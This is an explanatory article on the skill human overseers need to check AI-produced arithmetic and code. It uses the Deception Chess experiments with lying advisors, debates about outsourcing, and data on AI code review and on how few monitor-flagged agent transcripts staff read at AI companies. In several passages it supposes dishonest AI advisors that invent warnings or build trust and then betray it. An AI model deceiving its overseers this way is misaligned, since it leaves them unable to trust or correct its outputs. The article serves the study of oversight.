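# How much skill human overseers need to check AI arithmetic and code

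## The question and the chess games that raised it

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, a person called the overseer decides whether to accept, reject or act on what an AI system produces. The overseer might be a bookkeeper who signs off a spreadsheet that an AI system filled in, or a programmer who adds AI-written code to a company's website. A faulty output is an AI answer, calculation or program containing an error that the overseer should detect.

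A supervisor who can do the work can check it by redoing a piece and comparing the results. This method stops working when the AI system is better at the task than the supervisor, who may be unable to produce the answer alone, follow the steps, or tell which step to recheck. The supervisor then has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the program runs, whether the figures agree with one another, whether a second AI system flags a problem, or whether the explanation sounds right. A persuasive explanation is weak evidence, because a capable system can produce one for a wrong answer too.

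How much skill do people need to check an AI's arithmetic and code? One view is that catching ordinary mistakes is the job of the AI systems that advise the overseer, and that a fair test of oversight must show whether they do it. The opposing view is that oversight fails, and tests of it are misleading, unless the human has some minimum of skill. Both views appeared, in almost those words, in the comments under an account of an amateur chess game.

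### Terms

An advisor is a person or AI system that is more skilled than the overseer at the task and recommends actions or comments on outputs. The skill gap is the difference in ability between the overseer and either the advisor or the system under oversight. A routine error is a mistake that someone with ordinary training in the task would recognise once shown it, such as a wrong sum or a program that crashes on an empty list. Baseline competence is the minimum skill at the task that an overseer needs for oversight to work, or for a test of that oversight to be informative.

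Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems that outperform them at the task. Researchers sometimes test these methods with sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts who took no part in the supervision grade the result. It is called sandwiching because the model's skill falls between that of the two groups. In debate, one of the methods being tested, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them.

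Two numbers describe how well an overseer checks. The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs she rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs she rejects. Neither means much without a comparison, and the natural one is deference, which means accepting every output. Suppose an AI system returns 100 calculations, ten of them wrong, and an overseer rejects eight of the wrong ones and nine of the 90 correct ones. Her detection rate is 80 per cent and her false alarm rate is 10 per cent, but she has made the right decision 89 times, one fewer than if she had accepted everything. Her checking was worthwhile only if accepting a wrong calculation does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

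Experimenters must know which outputs are wrong to compute these rates, so they often plant mistakes, called seeded errors, in the outputs themselves. Outside experiments, nobody has a list of the mistakes. The hardest case in programming is the silent defect, a fault that passes the available checks and shows no sign on screen.

### The first game

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, suggested on Facebook a test of whether people could have AI "do their alignment homework", meaning the research into how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The difficulty is that nobody could be sure the AI's answers were honest. Yudkowsky's test replaced the research with chess. A weak player takes advice from three experts, two of whom are lying, and the experimenter checks whether the player improves. Others have proposed a version with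 a single AI advisor that is randomly assigned to be friendly or hostile to the player.

A LessWrong forum user who posts as Zane took up Yudkowsky's suggestion. The forum's index page *Chess* dates Zane's call for players to 25 October 2023 and the account of the first game to 3 November. The opponent had to reliably beat the weak player and lose to the advisors, so that a win for the weak player would mean they had followed good advice despite the liars.

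*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes how the first game fell short of that design. The player, Alex, had a playing strength of very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation scale, and the advisors were at about 1500 to 1600. Under the standard rating formula, a 700-point rating gap means that the stronger side should take about 98 per cent of the game points. Even so, no available opponent fitted neatly between them, and Zane settled for the program Komodo 12, estimating its true strength at 1200 to 1300. Zane was the honest advisor, and two other users, aphyer and Adam Yedidia, were the liars. The four talked on Discord for about two and a half of the three hours allowed, and Alex posted a screenshot after each move.

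Alex won, although he misjudged his advisors and thought it 70 per cent likely that aphyer was the honest one. He had made little effort to work out who was honest. Instead, he asked whether each suggested move left him better off than the alternatives, treated unanimous advice as a strong signal, and avoided positions that looked risky. He reported that judging moves this way was much easier than finding them.

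The result was partly luck. At move 21 Zane, the honest advisor, recommended an aggressive queen move. Aphyer, one of the liars, privately thought it was the best move but invented a worry that the queen would get trapped, and Alex played something quieter. Chess engine analysis later showed that the trap was real, so Aphyer's lie had saved Alex from a possibly losing blunder. Aphyer had planned to build trust first and betray it late, but the computer opponent's position collapsed before he could. Zane found the outcome mildly hopeful but had reservations because the skill gap was small, the clock was short and the liars had contributed many good moves in the first half.

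### The second game

The second game had a much weaker player, Max Thibodeaux, who was new to chess. He played Black against Komodo 10, which is officially rated 1400 on Chess.com but is weaker than that rating suggests. Conor Bekaert was the honest advisor, and Blake Young and Henri Lemoine were the dishonest ones. All three advisors were rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com. As in the first game, the limit was three hours for the whole game and the discussion took place on Discord.

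In chess notation, each square has a letter for its column and a number for its row. A square name alone, such as h6, means a pawn move to that square, and a capital letter in front marks another piece. Max did not know the notation well. The trouble began at move two, when the advisors suggested a pawn move to c5 or a knight move to c6 and Max put his bishop on f5, possibly because he had misunderstood them. The move did no lasting damage. At move five the computer gave away a pawn, and Max took it with Blake's encouragement. A liar has reason to give good advice early to gain trust, as aphyer had done in the first game.

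Over the next ten moves the advisors disagreed. At move ten Conor wanted to exchange bishops, but the group preferred a pawn advance. At move eleven the advisors could not agree, and Max brought his queen out to g5. Two moves later the queen was on g2, deep in White's position. Blake and Henri then urged an immediate attack on a White pawn, but Conor persuaded Max to bring out a bishop first.

At move 15 the advisors recommended h6. Max got confused about the notation again and played g6, moving the g-pawn instead of the h-pawn. A Black pawn on h6 would have guarded g5, where White's queen went two moves later. Conor strongly advised trading queens at that point, but Max followed Blake and Henri and moved his knight to g4.

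He was still in the game. White made another mistake at move 20, and Max's knight captured a pawn on c2, giving check and attacking the rook on a1. White's king stepped aside. Each queen could now take the other, and it was Max's turn. Blake suggested capturing the rook. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder. The group was short of time, and Max took the rook at once (22...Nxa1). White then took his queen. If Max had exchanged queens first, he could still have captured the rook on the next move. The game was now effectively over, and White gave checkmate at move 34.

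Max said afterwards that he had been sure Blake was lying, but it is unclear whether he became sure before or after he lost his queen. He had not understood that there were two liars. When Zane told him, he named Henri as the second with 90 per cent confidence. Oddly, Max lost his game despite working out who the liars were, while Alex had trusted a liar and won.

Zane mainly blamed the shortage of time. Max could seldom think for long because he feared running out of time later, although the players used only a little over two of their three hours. Zane also worried about the wider skill gap. The advisors could hardly discuss anything beyond the next move or two with a beginner, so they fell back on general strategic ideas. This made it harder for Conor to show that his suggestions were better than the liars'. Zane also listed the short clock and the confusion over notation and rules as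 apparent confounders, meaning outside factors that interfere with what an experiment is trying to measure.

Zane later mentioned, in a comment on *Deception Chess*, having organised only two games. Two games with different players, opponents and advisors cannot establish how often overseers fail or why, but they are useful for the details of what went wrong and for the disagreement that followed.

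### The dispute in the comments

"Those aren't confounders," one commenter replied. The commenter argued that the experiment ought to include people who are confused about the rules, misread the notation and have no time to sort it out, because people who one day take advice from AI systems on alignment will be in the same position. People get their Python syntax wrong and make basic algebra errors all the time. The commenter wrote that preventing such errors is part of the advisors' job, so a test has to measure how well advisors with far more expertise than the human can anticipate and prevent them.

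A commenter called Bezzi agreed with the point about the clock but disagreed about notation. Nearly all the legal moves in any chess position are terrible, Bezzi argued, so a beginner who keeps misreading the notation would lose even if every advisor were trustworthy. Somebody replied that most options in reality are terrible too. Bezzi thought it was fair to expect some baseline skill from the human, and compared running the experiment with someone who doesn't know the rules to giving a grandmother who has never written code a hard programming task and an AI advisor. Nobody, Bezzi added, would ever ask her to align a powerful AI.

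The answer was that everyone alive may be in the grandmother's position, since people today quite plausibly understand the skills needed to align a superintelligence about as well as she understands Python. On this view, giving her the programming task, with advisors of varying honesty, would be another great test, and perhaps a better one than chess.

Zane agreed with Bezzi. Nobody had intended the notation trouble, and Zane doubted that it carried over to the real case, where people would know their goal but be confused about which actions serve it. Zane did stop calling the short clock a "confounder", which had been a deliberate part of the design.

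A commenter suggested that if all the advisors were honest, they would stop after the first misunderstanding and spend a few minutes teaching the player the notation. The commenter asked whether anyone had tried this, and added that it would also be worth knowing if fear of the liars had kept the honest advisor from proposing a pause or the player from agreeing to one. Zane answered that Conor had explained some notation during the opening and that Zane had explained a little as well. The player still moved the wrong pawn at move 15.

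Another participant objected that slips of this kind have nothing to do with deception, and that an experiment about deception fails if such slips decide the result. The reply was that confusion can also limit a person facing dishonest advisors, so experiments should allow for it.

### Slips and faulty outputs

The commenters were arguing about two different failures. The first was an overseer's slip, a routine error the overseer makes while acting on advice. Max played g6 on the board when the recommendation in the chat was h6. The second was a failure to reject a faulty output. Blake's suggestion to capture on a1 was bad, and Max understood it and carried it out exactly.

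The same distinction applies to arithmetic and code. An overseer slips if she copies a correct total into the wrong column, and misses a faulty output if she accepts a total that was already wrong. The spreadsheet may look identical in both cases, which is one reason people easily argue about the two errors as if they were a single problem.

Slips and faulty outputs differ in who can stop them. Any honest advisor who sees what the overseer has done can point out a slip, and in most office work, unlike chess, the overseer can then take it back. Slips also do harm when every advisor is honest, which was Bezzi's complaint about using them to study deception. With a faulty output, the error comes from the AI side and the overseer has to refuse it. An honest advisor may help, but the overseer still has to decide whether to believe him, as Max did when Conor strongly objected to the capture on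 a1. Honest advisors can also produce faulty outputs, as Zane did in the first game when he recommended a bad queen move in good faith.

The first commenter called such errors the advisors' responsibility and gave slips of syntax and algebra as examples. Extending that responsibility to faulty outputs requires a further argument, since the advisors would then be answerable for mistakes that may be their own. Bezzi's demand for baseline skill needs a similar extension in the other direction, because a person who never misreads a chess move may still be unable to tell a good move from a bad one.

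### Four abilities

The baseline competence Alex and Max relied on consisted of at least four abilities, and a person can have some of them without the others.

One is using the notation, which means turning a written instruction or result into the thing it stands for. In chess this is knowing which pawn h6 refers to. In arithmetic it includes reading units and decimal points correctly, and in Python, knowing that a single equals sign stores a value while a double one compares two values. Max was weak at this, and a few hours of practice would probably have fixed most of it.

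Doing the task takes much more skill. It means finding a good move, working out the sum or writing the program without help. Alex could do this modestly well, and Max could hardly do it at all. The advisors did it better than either of them but still misread the position at move 21 of the first game.

Checking a result means deciding whether a given answer is right. Alex said he judged moves more easily than he found them. That is one player's impression of one game, but it shows why checking deserves its own name. To save himself at move 22 of the second game, Max needed only to check whether White could take his queen. That requires knowing how queens move, not the years of study that separate a beginner from a player rated 1900. Other bad moves lose only after a long sequence of replies, and a beginner has no such simple check for them.

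Knowing when to check means using limited attention in the right place. Max could not examine every suggestion for as long as he wanted, and Conor's protest was a clear cue to spend some of the remaining time on that capture. Alex, the better player, had a similar lapse. Aphyer recalled that when the other two advisors had agreed on a move, he mentioned an alternative in passing, and Alex played it without telling anyone or waiting for comments. Knowing when to check can matter even more in programming, because a silent defect gives no cue. An overseer who sees no reason to open a file will miss the fault in it, even if she could have found it within a minute.

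## The view that advisors should catch routine errors

People who hold that advisors should catch routine errors have in mind cases where the advisor knows more and can prevent a mistake with little effort, while the other person doesn't know one is coming. For example, an advisor who had read the faulty file could tell the overseer to open it. Similarly, at move 15 of the second chess game, Max was about to move the wrong pawn. He probably wouldn't have made that mistake if his advisors had asked him which pawn he meant.

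More skilled overseers would still make routine errors. Experienced programmers mistype variable names, and mathematicians drop minus signs. Training makes these slips rarer, but people still make them when they are tired, hurried or distracted. An advisor with far more skill should know which slips people tend to make at each step.

The commenter who defended the second game took the argument further by comparing today's researchers to a grandmother who has never programmed. If the comparison holds, careful recruitment won't find a qualified overseer, because nobody is qualified yet. Overseers would have to get help from the advisors, and a test that admitted only competent overseers would measure an easier problem than the real one. The comparison is a guess, because nobody can measure the skill gap between people and a system that does not exist, but it is still a reason to include very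 wide gaps in the tests.

### Responsibility, prediction and testing

The commenter said that catching routine errors is the advisors' job and that a fair test of oversight must measure whether they do it. The commenter did not predict that advisors would catch these errors, but the view is easy to mistake for optimism about AI advice because that prediction often appears with the other two claims.

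A pessimist who expects AI advisors to let many errors through, because they are careless, dishonest or unable to make themselves understood, can still say that catching errors is their job. A patient who distrusts a surgeon likewise still holds the surgical team responsible for counting the sponges. The pessimist also has more reason than an optimist to want the test, because if the experimenters excluded every game in which the player misread the notation, they would throw out the failures she expects.

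Zane and the commenter disagreed mostly about testing. Someone could accept that Max's kind of confusion would not arise in the real case and still think an honest advisor should point out any slip they see.

Managers can cause problems by confusing the claim that a reviewer should catch errors with the claim that the reviewer does catch them. A manager who says "the AI reviewer is responsible for catching that" has assigned a task, but she doesn't know whether the reviewer catches errors until somebody counts the ones that get past.

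### The argument from division of labour

If the bookkeeper with the AI-written spreadsheet has an hour to approve 200 rows, re-adding them all would leave her no time to ask why the sheet includes sales from a branch that closed in March. A second AI system, or an ordinary program, can recompute every row in moments but may have no record that the branch closed. It therefore makes sense to have the machine check the sums so that she can look into the branch's sales.

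The argument for leaving routine errors to the advisor holds even if the human overseer adds more reliably. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, each party should do the work at which its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest. If the overseer spends an hour on sums, she has an hour less for the things only she knows. Anyone who insists that overseers recheck the arithmetic has to show that finding those errors is worth more than asking the questions they would no longer have time for.

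This arrangement works only if the advisor does the routine checks, which can be hard for the overseer to confirm. A bookkeeper who sees a message that the rows add up would see the same message if the check had failed to run. People who hire experts often have the same difficulty telling whether the work was done.

### Clients who cannot judge the work

The alignment researcher John Wentworth focused on this problem in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He began with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it can be done in principle. Wentworth thought the client's ignorance is usually the main obstacle when people try to outsource thinking they could not do themselves.

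Wentworth described several ways that hiring an expert can go wrong. The expert may profit by delivering something that looks right and hiding the problems. Both sides may believe they have understood each other when neither has. An honest expert may ignore the client's muddled instructions and guess wrongly what the client wants. The client may also have hired the wrong person, since it takes some expertise to recognise an expert. In Wentworth's examples the client doesn't notice the failure, and so has no reason to ask for a correction or try somebody else.

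In an earlier forum exchange, Wentworth used a contract as his example. A business owner has a rough idea of what she wants from a deal but knows little law, and her lawyer knows the law but not what she wants. He compared the owner to a non-expert supervising an AI model and the lawyer to the model. The test is whether the two of them can write a contract as good as one by a business owner who is also an expert in contract law. He wrote that people have faced this problem for centuries and that he expected the owner with legal expertise to do much better in most cases. The reply was that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do just as well. That is impractical in ordinary business, but AI systems might be able to do the equivalent of a great deal of extra thinking for the overseer.

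Wentworth's argument is strongest for faulty outputs that stay hidden, such as a missing clause that the owner discovers only when the deal fails. It does little to weaken the case for advisors catching the overseer's own slips, such as a wrong date on a form.

Commenters thought Wentworth's argument proved too much. Jonathan Paulson pointed out that most office work consists of outsourced thinking, and that people can often be confident a job is right without being able to do it. No one could design an iPhone or an airliner alone. Wentworth answered that outsourcing usually succeeds for other reasons: the buyer could have done each piece of the work herself, the product is standardised, or the real aim is to keep up appearances in front of non-experts. He gave medicine as an example of standardised work, where patients are easily fooled but other doctors have at least some idea of which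 treatments should work.

That concession supports the view that advisors should catch errors. Patients get some protection because doctors can recognise one another's mistakes, and a company that has one AI system review another's code hopes for similar protection. The protection is weaker if the reviewer shares the author's blind spots. Suppose two per cent of AI-written changes contain a routine error and the reviewer misses a tenth of them. One change in 500 then goes through with an error. But if neither system recognises that kind of error, the rate is still one in 50, and the reviewer's approval makes the code look safer to the overseer than it is.

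In the most detailed reply, a commenter called DirectedEvolution argued that a non-expert can outsource even novel work if she can easily verify success, she can credibly offer to pay for it, and people capable of the work exist. The Moon landing was extremely hard to achieve, but anybody could see that the astronauts had arrived and come home. Similarly, a conventional trial showed that the mRNA vaccines worked, though they were hard to develop. Another commenter, Simon Fischer, said the same of much software, where the client asks for a feature and then clicks around the program to see whether it is there.

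Wentworth gave his uncle's experience as a counterexample. His uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write a simple app for keeping track of customers, and the result was a mess. Fischer objected that nobody needs to write code to see that an app is slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed, and said his uncle had noticed. But his uncle could not tell a good developer from a bad one in advance, and he could not afford to pay for one app after another until he found a competent developer.

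Both sides can be right about the app, because clicking around tests only what the client thinks to try. On the first day, the uncle will notice a button that does nothing. If the app drops a customer whose surname contains an apostrophe, he may not find out until she complains that nobody came. The same goes for arithmetic. A total that doesn't match the bank statement is easy to catch without understanding how the software calculated it, but a depreciation charge based on the wrong rate may be consistent with everything else on the page. Non-experts can therefore outsource safely where failures are easy to see, or where someone has built a check that reveals them. DirectedEvolution accepted that alignment research has no such check at present, and agreed with Wentworth that verifying the solution is the hard part.

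Wentworth also considered how good design could prevent errors, using the example of an aeroplane with identical levers, side by side, for the wing flaps and the landing gear. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels by mistake, until designers put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. Similarly, a spreadsheet that rejects dates in a money column prevents an overseer's slip. But the designer has to know which mistakes to guard against, so in a difficult field the designer must be an expert or work closely with one. On the view that advisors are responsible for routine errors, advisors should do this design work because they have that knowledge.

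### When relying on an expert is rational

The philosopher John Hardwig defended relying on people one cannot check in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985). He considered a layperson who believes something because an expert does, although she lacks the expert's evidence and might not be able to follow it. Hardwig argued that she has good reason for her belief if she has good reason to think the expert has good reason for it, though many philosophers would call her belief poorly grounded. Working the matter out alone could be less rational, because she is more likely than the expert to get it wrong. Experts depend on one another in the same way, as in Hardwig's example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced the result alone.

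On this argument, the bookkeeper can rationally accept a calculation without repeating it if she has reasons to trust the advisor. With a human accountant, these include qualifications, a reputation and colleagues who might notice poor work. With an AI advisor, she would want to know how often it misses errors in spreadsheets like hers, and whether it reports the errors it finds. Someone has to measure this, but it need not be her, just as patients don't have to run their doctors' licensing exams.

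Hardwig's argument is compatible with Wentworth's, because Hardwig asked whether reliance can be reasonable and Wentworth asked how it usually turns out. The uncle may have chosen his developer sensibly on the evidence he had and still got a bad app. Together the two arguments make testing the advisors more important, since an overseer who cannot judge the work has to rely on what others have learned about whoever did it.

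### How far software companies have moved

Software companies are already handing this work to AI systems. Programmers usually propose a change to shared code in a pull request, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main program. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. Their volume had reached 3.1 times the early-2025 level for all pull requests, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

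The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at around half. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. Reviewers may read code carefully before approving it without comment, so these figures do not show that people had stopped looking, but they suggest that the time for detailed review did not grow with the amount of code. Late in the study, the company began to let some pull requests through on AI review and automatic approval.

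He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-authored code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature. These results mildly support the prediction that AI reviewers will catch routine errors, but both measures depend on somebody noticing a fault, so a silent defect goes uncounted until it does harm or someone happens to find it. He and colleagues also warned that the company may have applied the AI label to safer changes, and that their measures miss defects and long-term maintenance problems.

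Reviewers can have more mistakes to find even when a model makes fewer per line than the programmer it assists, because developers who use AI change more code. At April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer was changing about 2.2 times as many lines per month as before, so routine errors per line would have to fall by more than half to keep each developer's monthly total from rising.

The pattern in public code is less uniform. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few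 prolific contributors accounted for it. The rate fell below 30 per cent for contributors whose work showed the strongest signs of automation, whom the researchers call fleet operators. Their rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so automation cannot explain the whole difference from other contributors.

People at the leading AI companies read a tiny fraction of what AI agents do, often after other agents have reviewed it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) collects figures from the companies' voluntary reports. Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of those. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read about one in a million, or fewer. OpenAI's reports imply that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its agents' internal coding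 sessions were sent on for review. These figures cover records of the agents' work, and a programmer may still read the finished code, so they do not show how much code goes unread.

The companies have in effect accepted the claim about responsibility, but they have published much less to support the prediction. He and colleagues observed that researchers are only beginning to evaluate the automated reviewers now used in place of people.

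### Whether the overseer believes the warning

Conor warned Max against taking the rook, as an advisor should under this view, but Max took it anyway. The main objection to relying on advisors is that a warning only helps if the overseer believes it, and an overseer who cannot judge the work may also be unable to judge the warning.

There is a good reply for routine errors, because the advisor can point to the exact place. If the advisor says "Row 14 adds 37 and 48 and gets 75", the bookkeeper can check that in a few seconds, whether or not she trusts the advisor. In Max's game, "White's queen can take yours" would have been enough for anyone who knew how queens move. The advisor does the laborious work of searching, and the overseer only has to look. Advisors who take responsibility for errors should therefore also be responsible for giving warnings the overseer can check.

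An AI reviewer can greatly reduce how much code an overseer has to inspect, even when many of its warnings are false. Suppose it examines 1,000 code changes, of which 20 contain a routine error. It flags 18 of those and, mistakenly, 49 of the 980 sound ones. An overseer who obeys every warning stops 18 errors but also rejects 49 good changes. If she tires of false alarms and ignores the reviewer, all 20 errors go through. An overseer who can recognize a real error when shown it needs to inspect only the 67 flagged changes. She stops 18 errors and rejects no good changes, but misses the two errors the reviewer didn't flag.

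Evidence from scientific peer review suggests that false warnings are a practical concern. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The AI reviewers, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewer, but their criticisms were less often factually correct. The scientists judged the evidence behind the AI criticisms to be about as good as the human's, or slightly better, so the apparent strength of the evidence was a poor guide to which reviewer was more often right. Developers have released newer models since, and a dispute over a study's methods is harder to settle than a wrong sum. An overseer would still be unwise to accept a warning merely because it came with reasons.

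Dishonest advisors make this worse because they can invent warnings, as aphyer did in the first chess game. If the overseer can check a warning herself, such as a claim that 37 and 48 were added incorrectly, a false one may waste her time but is unlikely to mislead her. If the warning is about a danger ten moves away, she has to decide whom to trust, and the honest advisor may have no way to distinguish himself from the dishonest ones.

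If people don't believe an AI reviewer, a company can let it block or approve changes on its own, as the company in He and colleagues' study had begun to do with approvals. But then humans no longer oversee those changes, because they don't decide whether to accept them, and no one is responsible for overruling the reviewer if it is wrong.

The reply that advisors' warnings can be checked is also hard to reconcile with the comparison between researchers and the grandmother, which made the view seem so strong. The reply works for the bookkeeper because she can add. The grandmother, who has never programmed, cannot recognise a mishandled edge case even when an advisor highlights the line, unless the advisor first teaches her what the line does or runs the program and lets her see it fail. If today's researchers are in her position with respect to superintelligence, many errors that are elementary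 to the advisors will not be routine for the researchers, who would have to take an advisor's word that anything was wrong even when it pointed to the exact error.

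## The view that overseers need a minimum of skill

People who think overseers need a minimum of skill point to cases like that of the grandmother who has never programmed and cannot use her advisor's help, even though the advisor does everything right. They argue that overseers need some ability to catch errors themselves, however good their advisors are.

Bezzi's comments on the second chess game supported both parts of the view, about oversight and about tests of oversight, but a person can accept one without the other. For example, an engineer might insist that only trained staff approve code and still want to test what happens when untrained staff approve it.

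### Reading the advice correctly

Overseers have to carry out the advice they get, so they can ruin even perfect advice by misreading it. If a task takes 40 correct instructions and the overseer misreads one in 20, her chance of following them all correctly is about 13 per cent. Bezzi made this complaint about Max's game, where a single wrong move could be fatal and Max could not take it back.

Mistakes in arithmetic and code are usually easier to catch and undo. If an advisor notices nine out of ten of her misreadings in time to undo them, her chance of finishing without a lasting mistake rises to about 82 per cent. The argument is therefore strongest where nobody notices the mistake, or where it takes effect at once, as when a bookkeeper reads a German supplier's "1.250" as one and a quarter and pays the invoice. It also supports only a low minimum of skill, because most people can learn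 a notation fairly quickly.

### Knowing when to check

Recognising that something needs checking can take much more knowledge. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a biology laboratory that tests AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. In one task, the agent had to label the frames of a fruit fly video according to whether a leg was on the ground or swinging through the air. Python numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, another programming language, numbers them from one. If the agent moves data between the two without allowing for this, every label shifts by one frame, but the program still runs without errors and the resulting graph looks plausible.

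The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had a quick check for whether an analysis was on track. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lines tracing them should alternate too. But the lines can still alternate after the labels have shifted. An overseer has to know that the two languages number items differently to suspect this fault. Anyone with ordinary programming experience would recognise the fault once it was pointed out, so it is a routine error as well as a silent defect.

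In another task, the agent had to compare the flies' speed with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have averaged each fly's measurements and then averaged across the flies. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic test. The scientists thought the agent had succeeded until they looked at how it had got the answer.

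Both cases show what someone had to know to find the error, but not how often an untrained person would miss it, because everyone involved was a specialist. Even the specialists nearly missed the second error.

People are also poor judges of their own understanding, according to *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on teaching university mathematics now that AI can do much of the coursework. Osano cites research in which students' confidence in their understanding of technical material correlated only weakly with their actual understanding. An overseer who wrongly believes she has followed a calculation has no reason to ask for help. Osano also claims that the least competent people are the worst at judging themselves, but a weak correlation across all students does not establish that.

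### Choosing between advisors

When advisors disagree, an overseer with no skill can sometimes choose well by counting votes. If three advisors are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. But if two of the three have agreed to give the same false answer, as Max's two dishonest advisors could have done, the majority is wrong whenever they give it.

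An overseer who cannot judge the substance of the advisors' arguments may rely on their presentation instead. Osano cites a 2003 study by Selden and Selden, who asked undergraduates to decide whether purported proofs proved a theorem. The students were often wrong and could be swayed by the format, the use of symbols or an air of authority, all of which a dishonest advisor can easily provide.

An overseer with a little skill can settle some disagreements between AI systems. Suppose one system calculates that a £200 invoice, reduced by 10 per cent and then by a further 5 per cent, comes to £171, and another calculates £170. A bookkeeper who understands percentages can work out that the first is right, however confident either sounds. Understanding percentages would not help her if the systems disagreed about whether the customer was entitled to the second discount.

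### Who would get the job

Bezzi remarked that nobody would ask his grandmother to align a powerful AI. His point was that employers choose who oversees important work, so a complete novice's failures may be weak evidence of how the chosen overseers would perform.

There is also a statistical reason to leave novices out of some tests. Suppose an experimenter compares two ways of presenting AI advice. Trained overseers reject 60 per cent of faulty outputs with one and 80 per cent with the other, while novices reject 5 per cent with either because they cannot read the outputs. If the experimenter tested only novices, they would wrongly conclude that the presentation makes no difference.

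Employers do not always choose overseers carefully, however. Passi and Singh warn that an organisation may keep its existing workflow and put a nearby person "in charge" of an AI agent. If that is common, a test restricted to well-qualified overseers will overstate how well oversight works.

### Cheap checks and full competence

Osano mainly argues that the skill an overseer needs depends on whether the work has a bounded check, which is one a person can use to confirm an answer without redoing the work. One task with a bounded check is finding an eigenvector of a matrix A, a non-zero vector v that A stretches, shrinks or reverses without otherwise changing its direction. This means that Av = λv, where λ is a number called the eigenvalue.

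To find an eigenvector v of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), a student would normally solve one equation for the eigenvalue λ and then others for v. But if an AI system proposes v = (1, 1) and λ = 3, even a student who couldn't solve those equations can check the answer, because she only has to multiply the matrix by v. The product is (2 + 1, 1 + 2), or (3, 3), which is three times v, so the answer is correct.

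The check can confirm an eigenvector other than the one the problem requires. The vector (1, −1) also passes, with λ = 1, even if the problem calls for the larger eigenvalue. Osano therefore expects the student to relate the result to the problem as well as substitute it back into the equation. Some of Osano's other bounded checks can only rule answers out. Checking that a probability is no greater than 1 rules out 1.3, for example, but does not show that 0.3 is correct.

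Other questions can't be checked by putting the answer back into an equation, such as whether a model suits the situation or whether a step in a proof is valid. Osano argues that people can judge these only if they could more or less have done the work themselves, and that they may need more skill than that, because spotting a plausible mistake is harder than avoiding one. The tasks for which AI is most useful tend to be of this kind. Osano supports the argument with examples but doesn't measure how much skill each kind of check takes.

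One of the examples is the choice between exponential growth, which never slows down, and logistic growth, which levels off. Suppose an AI-written forecast starts with 1,000 household subscriptions in a town and doubles them every year for five years. A bookkeeper can confirm that this gives 32,000, but she cannot tell from the arithmetic whether the doubling will continue. If she knows that the town has only 20,000 households, she can reject the forecast without knowing anything about growth curves. So a question that seems to require an expert may have an easy check, but somebody has to think of it.

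Osano concludes from this that students should delegate only what they can independently verify. That limit varies by task, even for the same student. Applied to oversight, the rule means that the baseline competence an overseer needs also varies by task. The bookkeeper may be qualified to approve the column totals on one sheet but not the forecast on the next.

Calculators took over routine arithmetic without the collapse in numeracy that people had feared, which seems to count against this view. Osano replies that students learned the basics first, and that a calculator can only calculate, so people still had to learn to choose models and write proofs. AI systems, by contrast, produce plausible answers at every level and don't reliably show where they stop being dependable. Osano's source for AI's confident mistakes dates from 2023, and AI systems have since become much better at mathematics.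 Errors are therefore rarer, but that doesn't make the remaining ones easier to recognise.

Osano leaves open whether people must learn to do the work by hand before they can check it, or whether that is just how universities have usually taught mathematics.

### What EU law requires

The European Union has made competence a legal requirement for some overseers. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers, which develop AI systems or have them developed, and on deployers, which use the systems in their work. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed some of the duties and many of the dates.

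Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the circumstances, overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The rule doesn't specify how skilled those people must be.

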